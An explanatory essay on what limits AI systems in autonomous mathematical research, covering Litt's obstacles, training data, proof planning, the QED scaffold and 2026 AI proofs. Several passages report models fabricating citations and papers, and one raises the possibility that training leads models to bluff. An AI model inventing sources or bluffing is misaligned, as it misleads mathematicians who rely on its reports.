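# What limits AI systems in doing research mathematics on their own

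## What autonomous mathematical research would be, and the five obstacles named in 2025

An AI system does mathematical research autonomously when it produces new mathematics without a person supplying the mathematical ideas, choosing the route or sorting the good outputs from the bad. Autonomy comes in degrees. A program that proves a theorem by a method a mathematician suggested has a little, and one that picks a problem, solves it and writes a readable paper has far more. Nearly all of these programs are language models, which are neural networks that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and reason. In mid-2025 the best of them could solve hard contest problems for high-school students. By December 2026 they had produced proofs of several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, some with little human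 help. It is much less clear which parts of a mathematician's work still need a mathematician, and why.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's strongest high-school mathematicians. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and they must write full proofs. OpenAI's experimental model worked under the same time limits, without internet access or software tools, and solved five of the six problems. Three former medalists graded its proofs at 35 points out of 42, the lowest gold-medal score. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

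Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, called such a result "obviously immensely impressive" but did not think it put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon. (The hypothesis remained open for another sixteen months.) His reason, in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted on his blog, was that a contestant spends about 1.5 hours on a problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. (A year of full-time work is roughly 2,000 hours, more than a thousand times as long.) He listed what he thought stood in the way: "Long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards, lack of training data, etc." He did not claim to know for sure, thought that many of the same obstacles kept AI out of other jobs, and allowed that some or all of them might be overcome soon or might already have been.

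### How a reasoning model works

Understanding Litt's five terms requires knowing how developers build these systems. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word), and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model learns definitions, standard theorems and how proofs are usually written this way, and it learns most about the subjects the text covers most.

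Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a problem repeatedly, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the answer is a number, a program can compute the score by comparing the model's answer with the known one, and this score is called a verifiable reward. A proof can't be scored this way because it has no single answer to compare. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people behind OpenAI's contest model, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been very good at tasks that are easy to verify, and that proofs are not trivial to evaluate. She said the ability to grade outputs that are harder to verify was one of the main reasons for the gold-medal score.

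This kind of RL produces a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, trying approaches, checking steps and abandoning the ones that fail. Longer chains take more computation and tend to give better answers. Late in the project, Hsu's team extended the model's working time to hours, and she described the gains as surprising.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Everything the model takes into account, including the question and its own chain of thought so far, has to fit in that window. Developers partly get around this limit with a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes between calls and gives it tools such as a search engine. A model that works in a scaffold over many steps towards a goal is called an agent.

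Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary prose with formulas. These proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, and other readers judge whether they are right. Lean is a programming language in which the author spells out every step and a small program, the kernel, checks each one against the axioms of logic. The kernel rejects a wrong argument however fluent it is. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts language models, which are fuzzy and statistical, with the kernel, which is completely literal.

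Rewriting a proof in Lean (formalization) used to take a lot of work. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, a German article of August 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimated that formalizing a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks, even with all the necessary concepts already in the computer. Many such concepts are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how, a year later, an OpenAI model formalized ten research-level proofs with some help from the company's staff. Lean's kernel certifies that a formal proof establishes the formal statement, but the formal text may still differ from the English text it is meant to represent. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, pointed to cases where the two differed in ways that readers might miss.

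### Which obstacle bears on which task

Very roughly, a research project has six steps: find a question, learn what others already know about it, plan an approach, prove the lemmas (the intermediate statements that a large proof depends on), check the whole proof, and write it up. In practice, researchers return to earlier steps. When a lemma turns out to be false, they change the plan and sometimes the question.

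Litt's statement neither defined the five obstacles nor tied them to tasks. A natural reading goes like this:

| Task | Obstacles that bear on it most | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a question | Unclear rewards, lack of training data | No program can score a question for interest, and papers seldom record why the author chose it |
| Learn what is known | Lack of training data, long context | A narrow field may have only a handful of papers, and their background can overflow the context window |
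| Plan | Long-term planning | Evidence that a route is hopeless may arrive only after weeks of work |
| Prove the lemmas | Long context, consistency | Lemma 40 has to use the same definitions as lemma 3, which may have dropped out of the window |
| Check | Consistency, unclear rewards | One error can void everything, and for a proof in prose no program can settle whether there is one |
| Write up | Unclear rewards | Good readers disagree about what a good explanation is |

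Three of the five obstacles (context, planning and consistency) concern the length of the work, so an optimistic guess is that they should all fade as models learn to work for longer. Alex Wei, also of OpenAI's contest team, described progress to Scientific American in terms of how long problems take. Two years earlier, he said, researchers in his field were testing models on grade-school problems that a good mathematician solves in a second or two. They then moved to a contest with about ten minutes per problem, and then to the IMO, with ninety.

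The other two obstacles don't fit on that scale. Spending longer finding a question doesn't make it easier to score, and a month of computation doesn't add papers to a field that has only five. So if length was the main problem, we would expect systems to get good at the obstacles in the middle of the table first and stay weak at those on its edges.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. Ten further results followed on August 1. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), the company claimed on September 8 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October it released 372 results at once according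 to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), or 706 according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A claimed proof by Claude of Valiant's 1979 conjecture, about the limits of algebraic computation, followed within days (Globes, *Approaching super-intelligence*). In early December, researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used the model Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's conjecture, that any convex body can be covered by at most eight smaller copies of itself. Human involvement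 was minimal, according to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026).

These results differ a lot in autonomy. For the ten August results, OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts. Alpöge, by contrast, steered the search for the Riemann proof towards particular approaches, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

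### Proving a statement and doing research

Each of these results answers a question that somebody had already posed. For a famous conjecture, the first of the six tasks is already done, because people have chosen the question, stated it exactly and agreed that an answer would be worth having. Often they have done more of the work too, and some of the autonomous results have what Litt calls a "last mile" flavor because they finish a problem after deep recent work by others.

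In September, Litt's *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) argued that mathematical research cannot consist only of proving theorems. If it did, a computer could do it trivially by starting from the standard axioms of set theory and applying the rules of deduction forever, without considering what anything means. It could produce open problems just as easily, by conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order. Such a machine would eventually reach every provable theorem, but almost nobody would want to read the output, because the machine has no way to select which statements are worth attention. Someone who gives a model a well-known conjecture has already done a large part of that selection.

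Litt also argues that even a machine with good taste in questions and a beautiful expository style would not, in itself, produce human understanding. That may be right, but it is a claim about what mathematics is for, and such a machine would be doing autonomous research on any reasonable definition. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their world congress in July 2026, also mixes the question of what AI can do with the question of what mathematics is for. Even those who thought AI might come to beat people at every mathematical task bristled at the idea that mathematics would then be "solved".

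The line between proving and researching is also arguably blurry for the hardest problems. Terence Tao of UCLA said in a March 2026 interview, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are pretty sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they are right, anyone who proves it will have to develop some theory to do so. When the newsletter wrote about the November proof, it was still unknown whether the proof contains ideas that carry over to other problems. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, in rough shape, and mathematicians had only begun to go through it.

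There is less evidence about whether AI systems can pose questions. Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences remarked, in the report by Nakanune.ru, that the models solve problems people set for them and that nobody has yet seen them formulate scientific problems independently. Litt noted in August that a user can ask a coding agent to pick some conjectures, resolve them and check the work. But the agent is then choosing among conjectures that mathematicians have already posed, which is much easier than posing new ones.

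### How Litt changed his mind

In March 2025 Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, giving him three-to-one odds on a $250 stake. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, the best models can produce number theory papers at the level of those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, was publishing in 2025. The models may use at most $100,000 of computation per paper and may not receive detailed guidance on the mathematics. Litt himself will judge whether they meet the standard.

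Litt seemed likely to win his bet for most of a year. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes a January 2026 podcast in which he put the performance of current models at "about the level of a contest problem". A month later, he wrote in the essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* that he had slowly updated his timelines and now expected to lose (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI's ten results and more than three years before the deadline.

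No AI system had yet met the terms when Litt conceded. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* only that he expected one to do so very soon. The cost limit, at least, no longer looked like a constraint. OpenAI priced the tokens needed to find all ten August solutions at roughly $2,000, though it did not state in its announcement how many problems the model failed to solve.

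His account of where he went wrong is more useful than the bet itself. He told Be Giant that the models of early 2025 already "knew everything", and that a person who knew that much would almost certainly do really good mathematics. Because the models weren't doing it, he concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities proved much easier to acquire than he expected. Others proved unnecessary, because models still lack many of the skills that people use but, he said, make up for them with strengths that no person has. An obstacle on his 2025 list could therefore stop mattering even if no one removes it. He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now calls definitely untrue. The models' high-quality work so far covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

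By September, Litt was naming different weaknesses. He wrote that AI systems "arguably underperform us at theory-building, asking questions, exposition". The summary of *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview from the same month, adds intuition and big-picture understanding. Neither list includes context, planning or consistency. The comparison is loose because he named causes in 2025 and mostly tasks in 2026. Still, asking questions and exposition are at the edges of the table above, where unclear rewards and thin training data matter most and longer working time helps least. Litt does not treat even these gaps as stable, and he advised mathematicians against reorganizing their profession around them because models improve faster than universities adapt.

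## Learning a research field from little text

A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, which should help it learn what is already known, but the amount of text varies greatly by topic. Many textbooks prove the fundamental theorem of calculus, and students often discuss it online. A specialist technique might appear in only three or four papers, all written for people who already know the area. A definition invented last month doesn't appear in the training text at all.

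Repetition matters because each passage in pretraining changes the network's internal numbers (its weights) only slightly. The model gets far more practice with a theorem that appears in many wordings, along with examples, applications and typical mistakes, than with a formula that appears in a single paper.

*Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, an October 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested a Google reasoning model. (Google paid for the evaluation, and Epoch kept editorial control.) One problem was about the stack-sorting map, a procedure for rearranging a list of numbers. Solving it takes either a formula from a 2020 paper by Defant or a fresh derivation of that formula. In one attempt, Deep Think produced the right formula but credited it to a paper from 2000 that doesn't contain it. When the testers asked about this, it named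 the correct paper but put it in the wrong journal and gave links that didn't work. This looks like a half-remembered result, although Deep Think could also search the web, so it may not have relied on memory alone.

Text in Lean is much scarcer than mathematical prose. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the machine-written Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, including Mathlib, which a community spent years building.

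In the January 2026 podcast, Litt told Epoch AI that models were "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory, but better than he was at proving inequalities. He guessed that there is more data on inequalities and that it is easier to generate. He also gave a reason that has little to do with the amount of text. A model can write a program to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but probably no code would help with a conjecture about the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold (an object in algebraic geometry). So a field where models are weak may be short of text, useful tools, or both, and a model's scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

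### What papers leave out

Mathematicians leave most of their work out of their papers. A paper gives the theorem and a finished proof, but rarely the approaches that failed, the example that suggested the key lemma, or the reason for dropping a promising route. Litt told Epoch AI that he sometimes writes a paper that just presents a beautiful construction, even though finding it took a search and some thought about where to look. A model trained on that paper is exposed to the construction but not to the search. He also said that a solution that seems to arrive overnight typically follows months of thinking about the problem, and those months produce very little text.

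Later authors remove even more of the discovery process when they clean up a proof. In his public lecture at the 2026 mathematicians' congress, Terence Tao asked the profession to work more on digesting proofs, so that a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Tao was talking about human understanding, and a cleaned-up proof is certainly better for someone learning the theorem. But a model that is supposed to learn how to *find* theorems may learn more from the clumsy first proof, because that proof is closer to what the discoverer did.

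Famous problems are partly an exception, since people write surveys of what has failed. Dan Romik, one of two mathematicians whom Epoch AI hired to try Deep Think, asked it for a report on a famous open problem in number theory, covering past failures and promising new approaches. He thought the report would help anyone planning to work on the problem, and it cited a recent paper he hadn't known about. It contained no original ideas for a solution, though. This is only one report from one model, but it suggests that a good survey of failed approaches doesn't automatically lead to a new idea.

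Developers can replace some of the missing record with the models' own failures, because each failed attempt during RL gives a model practice with a dead end that no author wrote down. Some machine records are also public. For example, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) released full transcripts of the prompts and outputs of Aletheia, the Google DeepMind research agent they describe in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. The transcripts help somewhat by showing how a model searches, but they don't show how an expert in a narrow field decides after two months that a route is hopeless.

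### Knowledge in place of ideas

In January 2026, Litt thought that a model that had read nearly everything could score well without reasoning very far beyond what it had read. He said that when models were asked to prove a statement in algebraic geometry, they mostly looked in the literature for the statement or something very close to it, then added one or two steps of reasoning. He thought a graduate student who knew as much would do far more. He admitted that this account was "just based on vibes".

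In late 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. This was still useful, because the relevant papers can be scattered and use inconsistent terminology.

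Epoch has some numbers on this. Its FrontierMath benchmark has 350 problems, which range from advanced undergraduate level to early-career research and mostly have a number as the answer. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 10% in the hardest, which were records at the time. (Later models have left both scores far behind.) The authors of the easier-tier problems had rated each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it needed. Epoch AI then compared those ratings with Deep Think's results:

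| What the problem demands | Correlation with Deep Think's success | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background knowledge | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Precise execution | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 |

So Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background, and hardly worse on problems that needed more creativity. This doesn't show that the model was creative but short of knowledge, because all three correlations in the table are weak. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in results, and −0.09 for less than 1%. The ratings are also subjective, and Epoch points out that knowledge can substitute for creativity, since someone who has seen a trick doesn't need to invent it. An author may rate a problem as highly creative without realizing that the key technique is in an old paper the model has read. Epoch concluded that Deep Think had improved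 mainly by knowing more and applying that knowledge more precisely.

Testing creativity on its own requires a problem where reading doesn't help. Epoch used one from the 2024 IMO, in which a snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, no column has more than one, and the snail goes back to the start whenever it hits a monster. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail gets across, and the surprising answer is three. Deep Think failed in all ten tries, although in four of them it answered "three" with completely wrong reasoning.

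Feng and colleagues report that a stronger version of Deep Think solved the snail problem completely in January 2026. They caution that the solution may have been in the model's training data, but that was also true of the older version, which failed ten times. A lack of text about the problem therefore probably doesn't explain the earlier failure.

### Does scarce data cause made-up results?

Feng and colleagues write that language models often hallucinate (present invented material as fact) and understand specialized topics only superficially. They say both limitations likely stem from a scarcity of relevant training data.

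Some of their results fit this. They gave Deep Think increasing amounts of computation on olympiad problems and PhD-level exercises. Accuracy rose on both but was significantly lower on the exercises, and expert mathematicians found that mistakes and hallucinations made the model less useful for the longer reasoning that research needs. The team concluded that more computation alone would not be enough. If a model has never properly learned a technique, thinking for longer may not make up for that. But accuracy may have been lower on the exercises just because they are harder.

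Other evidence points to training. Paata Ivanisvili, the other mathematician in Epoch's test, gave Deep Think eight problems from his own research, and in six cases it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. He gave GPT-5 Pro the same problems and found its references substantially better. The relevant literature was equally thin for both models, so scarcity can't explain the difference unless one company had much better data. Feng and colleagues, discussing why models overlook their own errors, also raise the possibility that training encourages models to guess or bluff. Scarce data probably explains why a model lacks a reference, but whether it then invents one or reports that it has none seems to depend a lot on training.

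### Ways around the shortage

The easiest remedy is to let the model look things up while it works. Feng and colleagues found that internet access alone wasn't enough, and that they had to train the model extensively to use it. A model without search had justified a claim about a knot with a theorem from a fabricated paper, complete with journal, volume and page numbers. After the training, such obvious fabrications became much rarer, but subtler errors took their place. For example, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that isn't in it. Such errors take longer to catch because the reader has to open the paper.

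Search also depends on the quality of the literature. In September and October 2025, Litt counted 12 or 13 new papers that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and he judged from the style that language models had written them. A dozen junk papers hardly matter in a large field, but they would be most of the search results in a specialty with five real papers. Litt also guessed that better literature search had raised mathematicians' productivity by only a percent or two, since finding a particular lemma in a paper was never the main bottleneck.

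Developers can also generate training data. According to a Google representative whom Epoch AI cites, the company did this for Deep Think using AlphaProof, its 2024 system for writing proofs in Lean. The skill doesn't necessarily carry over, however. When Epoch gave Deep Think the hardest problem that AlphaProof had solved, Deep Think failed all ten times. Synthetic problems are also easiest to produce where a program can generate and check them (being checkable also makes them useful for rewards), so they tend to add data to subjects like inequalities that already have plenty. Litt suspected that OpenAI employed experts in optimization who had also skewed the supply by generating a lot of data in their own area.

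Autoformalization expands the existing literature. A specialist paper may skip a page of argument with the words "it is easy to see", but a Lean version has to include every step, so a model trained on the Lean version gets far more detail from the same paper. It gets no new mathematics, however, and the amount of text can be misleading. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the 17-million-line Riemann proof by a factor of about 220, to some 76,000 lines. That figure comes from a single newspaper report, but if it is right, nearly all of the largest body of Lean in existence is padding.

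A scaffold can also save notes so that an agent doesn't have to relearn a field in every session. In January 2026, this helped little in the fields where code helps least, because the models had little correct work to save. Litt described running a model in a loop, asking it to look for an interesting example of some phenomenon and keeping track of the examples it had already tried. In algebraic geometry, he said, it would "basically fail 100% of the time", because the models couldn't work through even one interesting example.

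### The results of late 2026

AI systems have improved in the fields that Litt called weak in January, so thin specialist literature no longer seems to be a hard limit. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* lists number theory and algebraic geometry among the fields that OpenAI's October release covered. The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. That sounds like Litt's breadth argument, but Keating never expected to see this theorem proved in his lifetime, so combining ideas from wide reading can achieve much more than it seemed to in January.

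The proof of the full hypothesis is a harder test of specialist knowledge. In a letter that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that it contains "an astounding amount of mathematics", far more than he had imagined as a student. James Maynard, also of Oxford, had a similar first impression. Claude needed more than a superficial grasp of this mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so any specialist result that Mathlib lacks has to be proved in full somewhere in the 17 million lines and can't be replaced by an invented citation.

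This is strong evidence that a model can now use advanced techniques that only specialists write about. It's weaker evidence about fields with very little text, because number theory is one of the oldest and most studied parts of mathematics. People have written hundreds of papers and books on the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis alone. The October papers cover more fields, but a list of successes doesn't include the number of attempts. A model could solve half of the problems it tries in combinatorics and one in a hundred in some neglected area of geometry, and both fields would still appear on the list. Success rates by field, compared with the number of papers in each, would be much better evidence.

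### Objects with no literature

Mathematicians often invent new objects, and training text can't cover those invented after it was collected. The word "space" alone has gained many meanings. On a scheme, the basic kind of space in modern algebraic geometry, a function can equal zero at every point and still not be the zero function. On a stack, which is more general, a single point can have symmetries of its own. Mathematicians introduced perfectoid spaces around 2011 and condensed sets several years later, and each differs from ordinary spaces in its own way. Someone who reasons about any of these objects as if it were an ordinary space will reach false conclusions.

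A model would face the same danger, with less opportunity to unlearn the habits. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. A user can put a new definition into the context window, and the model can reason from it. But while the definition of schemes takes about a page, the examples and exercises that teach a student how schemes behave fill whole textbooks. Spending a year on those exercises changes a student's instincts, whereas a model with fixed weights starts each session with the same instincts as before, plus whatever notes fit in the window.

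Models have sometimes got around this by turning a question about a new object into one about old objects. Tony Feng and two co-authors had been studying certain constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights. They had worked out some examples but did not know how to determine all of them. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia found a general method without human intervention, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the people who had posed the problem. Aletheia could therefore draw on the large literature on combinatorics, even though almost nothing had been written about eigenweights. This is the developers' own account of one success, and we can't learn from it what happens when no such translation exists.

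The Riemann proof also involved very recent ideas. Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6, with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants, and ends on November 16. He had set out to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of which he called "already new and shocking". He says he guided Claude to the right analogous situation before it began to outpace him. Unless Anthropic retrained Claude during those six weeks, Claude must have worked with at least some of this material from its context window alone. So a model with fixed weights can use a new idea, at least when an expert has shown it where the idea might apply.

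Mathematicians can read the proof to find out whether Claude also had to invent concepts and then learn to use them with no literature. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much is new theory and how much is existing technique, and Hindustan Times expects the answer to take months or even years.

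## Planning a proof that takes weeks or months

Before proving anything, a mathematician starting on a hard problem has to choose a representation (the kind of object in which to restate the problem), lemmas that would together give the theorem, and an order in which to attack them. These choices are hard because weeks of work can pass before she can tell whether they were right.

A well-known puzzle shows how much the representation matters. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. Someone who tries different arrangements keeps getting stuck near the end, but these failures don't prove that the next arrangement will fail too. However, every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32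 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists. The proof takes a few lines once someone decides to count colours. The failed arrangements contain a clue, since whenever only two squares are left uncovered they have the same colour, but the solver has to think of checking the colours.

The order in which lemmas are tackled matters because some are riskier than others. If a plan has nine routine lemmas and one that may be false, it makes sense to start with the doubtful one, because the other nine are useless if it fails.

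### What an early sign is worth

Suppose a proof takes five decisions in a row, each with four options, only one of which leads anywhere. A guess is right one time in four, so a blind attempt gets all five right once in 1,024 times. If each wrong turn is visible at once, no decision takes more than four tries, and about 20 tries are enough for the whole proof. The cases in between depend on how late the bad news arrives:

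| When a wrong turn becomes visible | Tries needed, at most |
| --- | --- |
| At once | 20 |
| After two decisions | 36 |
| After three decisions | 80 |
| Only at the end | 1,024 |

If a proof depends on five decisions with four options each, and each choice takes a week to carry out, trying all 1,024 routes in full takes 5,120 weeks, or nearly a century. If the system can tell that a choice is wrong as soon as it has been carried out, the search takes at most 20 weeks.

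Much of the skill in planning a long proof is finding early signs of whether an approach will work. Mathematicians test a lemma on small cases, often by computer, before trying to prove it. They solve an easier version of the problem to see if the method works there. They also ask whether an argument would prove something known to be false, in which case it must contain a mistake.

If a proof requires five decisions with four options each, someone experienced enough to choose right three times in four would succeed in about one attempt in four, even without early signs of whether each choice was right. A company with enough computers could also run all 1,024 possible attempts in parallel, as long as it can recognize the one that worked. But ten such decisions give more than a million routes, compared with at most 40 tries if the signs are immediate. Readers can't tell from a finished proof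 which of these methods produced it.

Real mathematics is easier than this example because many theorems have several proofs. But the researcher has no list of four options to choose from, and the right one may be an approach no one has thought of. Training has a similar problem, since signs of whether a decision was good come late. RL that rewards only finished proofs treats a good first decision in a failed attempt the same as a bad one.

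Even real progress can be a poor sign of how close a proof is. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). But the company wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. A method that works for most of the zeros may be unable to handle the rest.

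People can also discover problems in a long proof only after years of work. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, worked for almost 12 years on his own proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He used no AI, partly because he didn't trust the systems with his ideas, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft on November 20. About eight hours later, he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo's former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, had called the proof credible and without major gaps, so the problems may be fixable, but it would have been much better to find them in the second year.

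### Eight hours of prompting, or one sentence

In a small experiment on how much guidance a model needs, Litt spent up to eight hours prompting GPT-5 Pro for a simple counterexample without giving it hints. A one-sentence hint had far more effect than those hours of prompting.

This is what we would expect from the branching example. A hint that settles two of the five decisions leaves three, so a blind attempt succeeds one time in 64 instead of one in 1,024. The counterexample was simple, so the model's difficulty must have been in working out where to look for it rather than in writing it down.

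Litt concluded that the eight hours of prompting could be automated. If the person contributes no mathematics and only asks the model to try again or try something different, a scaffold can do the same. His experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a human is needed than it first appears.

The hint is harder to automate because it contains a mathematical idea. But it is only one sentence long, so a model could propose several hundred such hints and follow up each of them. That would be sensible when looking for a simple counterexample, because checking a candidate is usually quick. When each route takes weeks to test, following up every hint would mean several hundred long projects, so the system again needs a way to drop the bad ones early.

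### Plans that models abandon

QED, an open-source scaffold that takes a research question from a person and tries to produce a complete proof without further guidance, came out of experiments with coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In these experiments, An, Ye and colleagues (*QED*, 2026) found that models usually make a plan before starting a proof but give it up too easily. When a step is difficult, the model switches to a completely different strategy. Over many rounds, it moves between plans that differ only superficially and never stays with one long enough to get through its hard steps. An and colleagues call this failure "unstable proof plans".

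If a model gives up on half of the hard steps it meets, it will finish a correct plan with five hard steps only one time in 32, even if it could have done every step. The model needs to distinguish an error it can fix from an approach that can't work, but the two look the same while the model is working, because the next step fails in both cases.

For harder problems, QED splits the work between agents. One of them, the decomposer, only plans. It writes a list of intermediate claims and records which ones depend on which. Each claim has to be a precise statement, so "show the function grows slowly" isn't allowed. The decomposer also rates the difficulty of each step, marks the most novel and difficult ones, and criticizes its own plan. A separate agent, the prover, then has to write a proof that follows the plan. Other agents check the proof, and one more, the regulator, reads their reports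 and chooses between three responses:

| What went wrong | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| The proof has errors but the plan is sound | The prover tries again with the same plan |
| The plan has gaps | The decomposer repairs the plan, and the prover starts again |
| The whole approach is flawed | The decomposer makes a new plan from scratch |

The decomposer can read why earlier plans failed, which helps it avoid repeating them. The numbers of proof attempts, plan versions and approaches are also limited. An and colleagues give the example of three attempts per version of a plan, two versions per approach and three approaches, for a total of 18 attempts.

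The regulator substitutes for early signs, but it acts only after the prover has written a complete proof and the checkers have read it. Its reports can point to the step that failed. The design also depends heavily on the regulator's diagnosis, and a model that can't tell a fixable error from a hopeless approach while proving may well make the same mistake when it acts as the regulator. The limits are then important because they stop the system from abandoning every plan or working on a bad one forever.

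An and colleagues also found that models wrote out routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest one with words like "clearly", instead of starting with the doubtful lemma. QED makes the prover tag the key original steps so that the checkers can see whether it has proved them.

Seven experts proposed 18 research projects for QED. To the best of their knowledge, none had a known solution, and each would be publishable if solved. The experts gave no guidance during the runs, and QED solved five of the projects, in algebraic geometry, probability, inverse problems and the equations of fluid flow. The experts judged three of the five comparable to work in established specialist journals. Many of the 13 projects QED didn't solve were longstanding open problems.

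With GPT-5.5 doing both the proving and the checking, QED wrote 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17 of them, and the experts agreed with all 17. So it rejected more than nine in ten of its own attempts, which is fine as long as it recognizes the good ones. (With only 17 cases, the true share of wrong proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about one in six.)

It's hard to say how much of this success comes from the planning. The score of 5 out of 18 is for the whole system, which also surveys the literature, can use several companies' models at once and checks proofs in two stages. Measuring the planner's effect would require running the same models on the same problems with the same amount of computation, with and without the decomposer. Even then, 18 problems would be too few, because the difference between solving five and three could easily be luck.

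An and colleagues briefly describe Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which works with a human researcher. A coordinating agent keeps a shared record of the project and divides the work so that several approaches can advance in parallel. In early tests, the system helped researchers solve open problems and find new directions. Because researchers took part, however, these successes don't show whether the system or the researcher came up with the plan that worked.

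### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof is the most important case for judging how well a model can plan. Most of the evidence comes from the four-page note that Alpöge published with the proof, which thezvi quotes at length.

The Riemann hypothesis limits how much the number of primes up to X can differ from a standard estimate. Roughly, the error can't be much larger than the square root of X. When X is a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, while the square root of X is a million. A proof has to establish this limit for every X.

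Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in an easier setting called function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument puts an upper bound on the number of solutions to an equation. The method is to build a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but vanishes several times over at every solution. (The polynomial (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3, because both it and its derivative are zero there.) A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with this multiplicity. If it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then m × N can't exceed D, so N is at most D/m, and for a given D a higher multiplicity gives a better bound.

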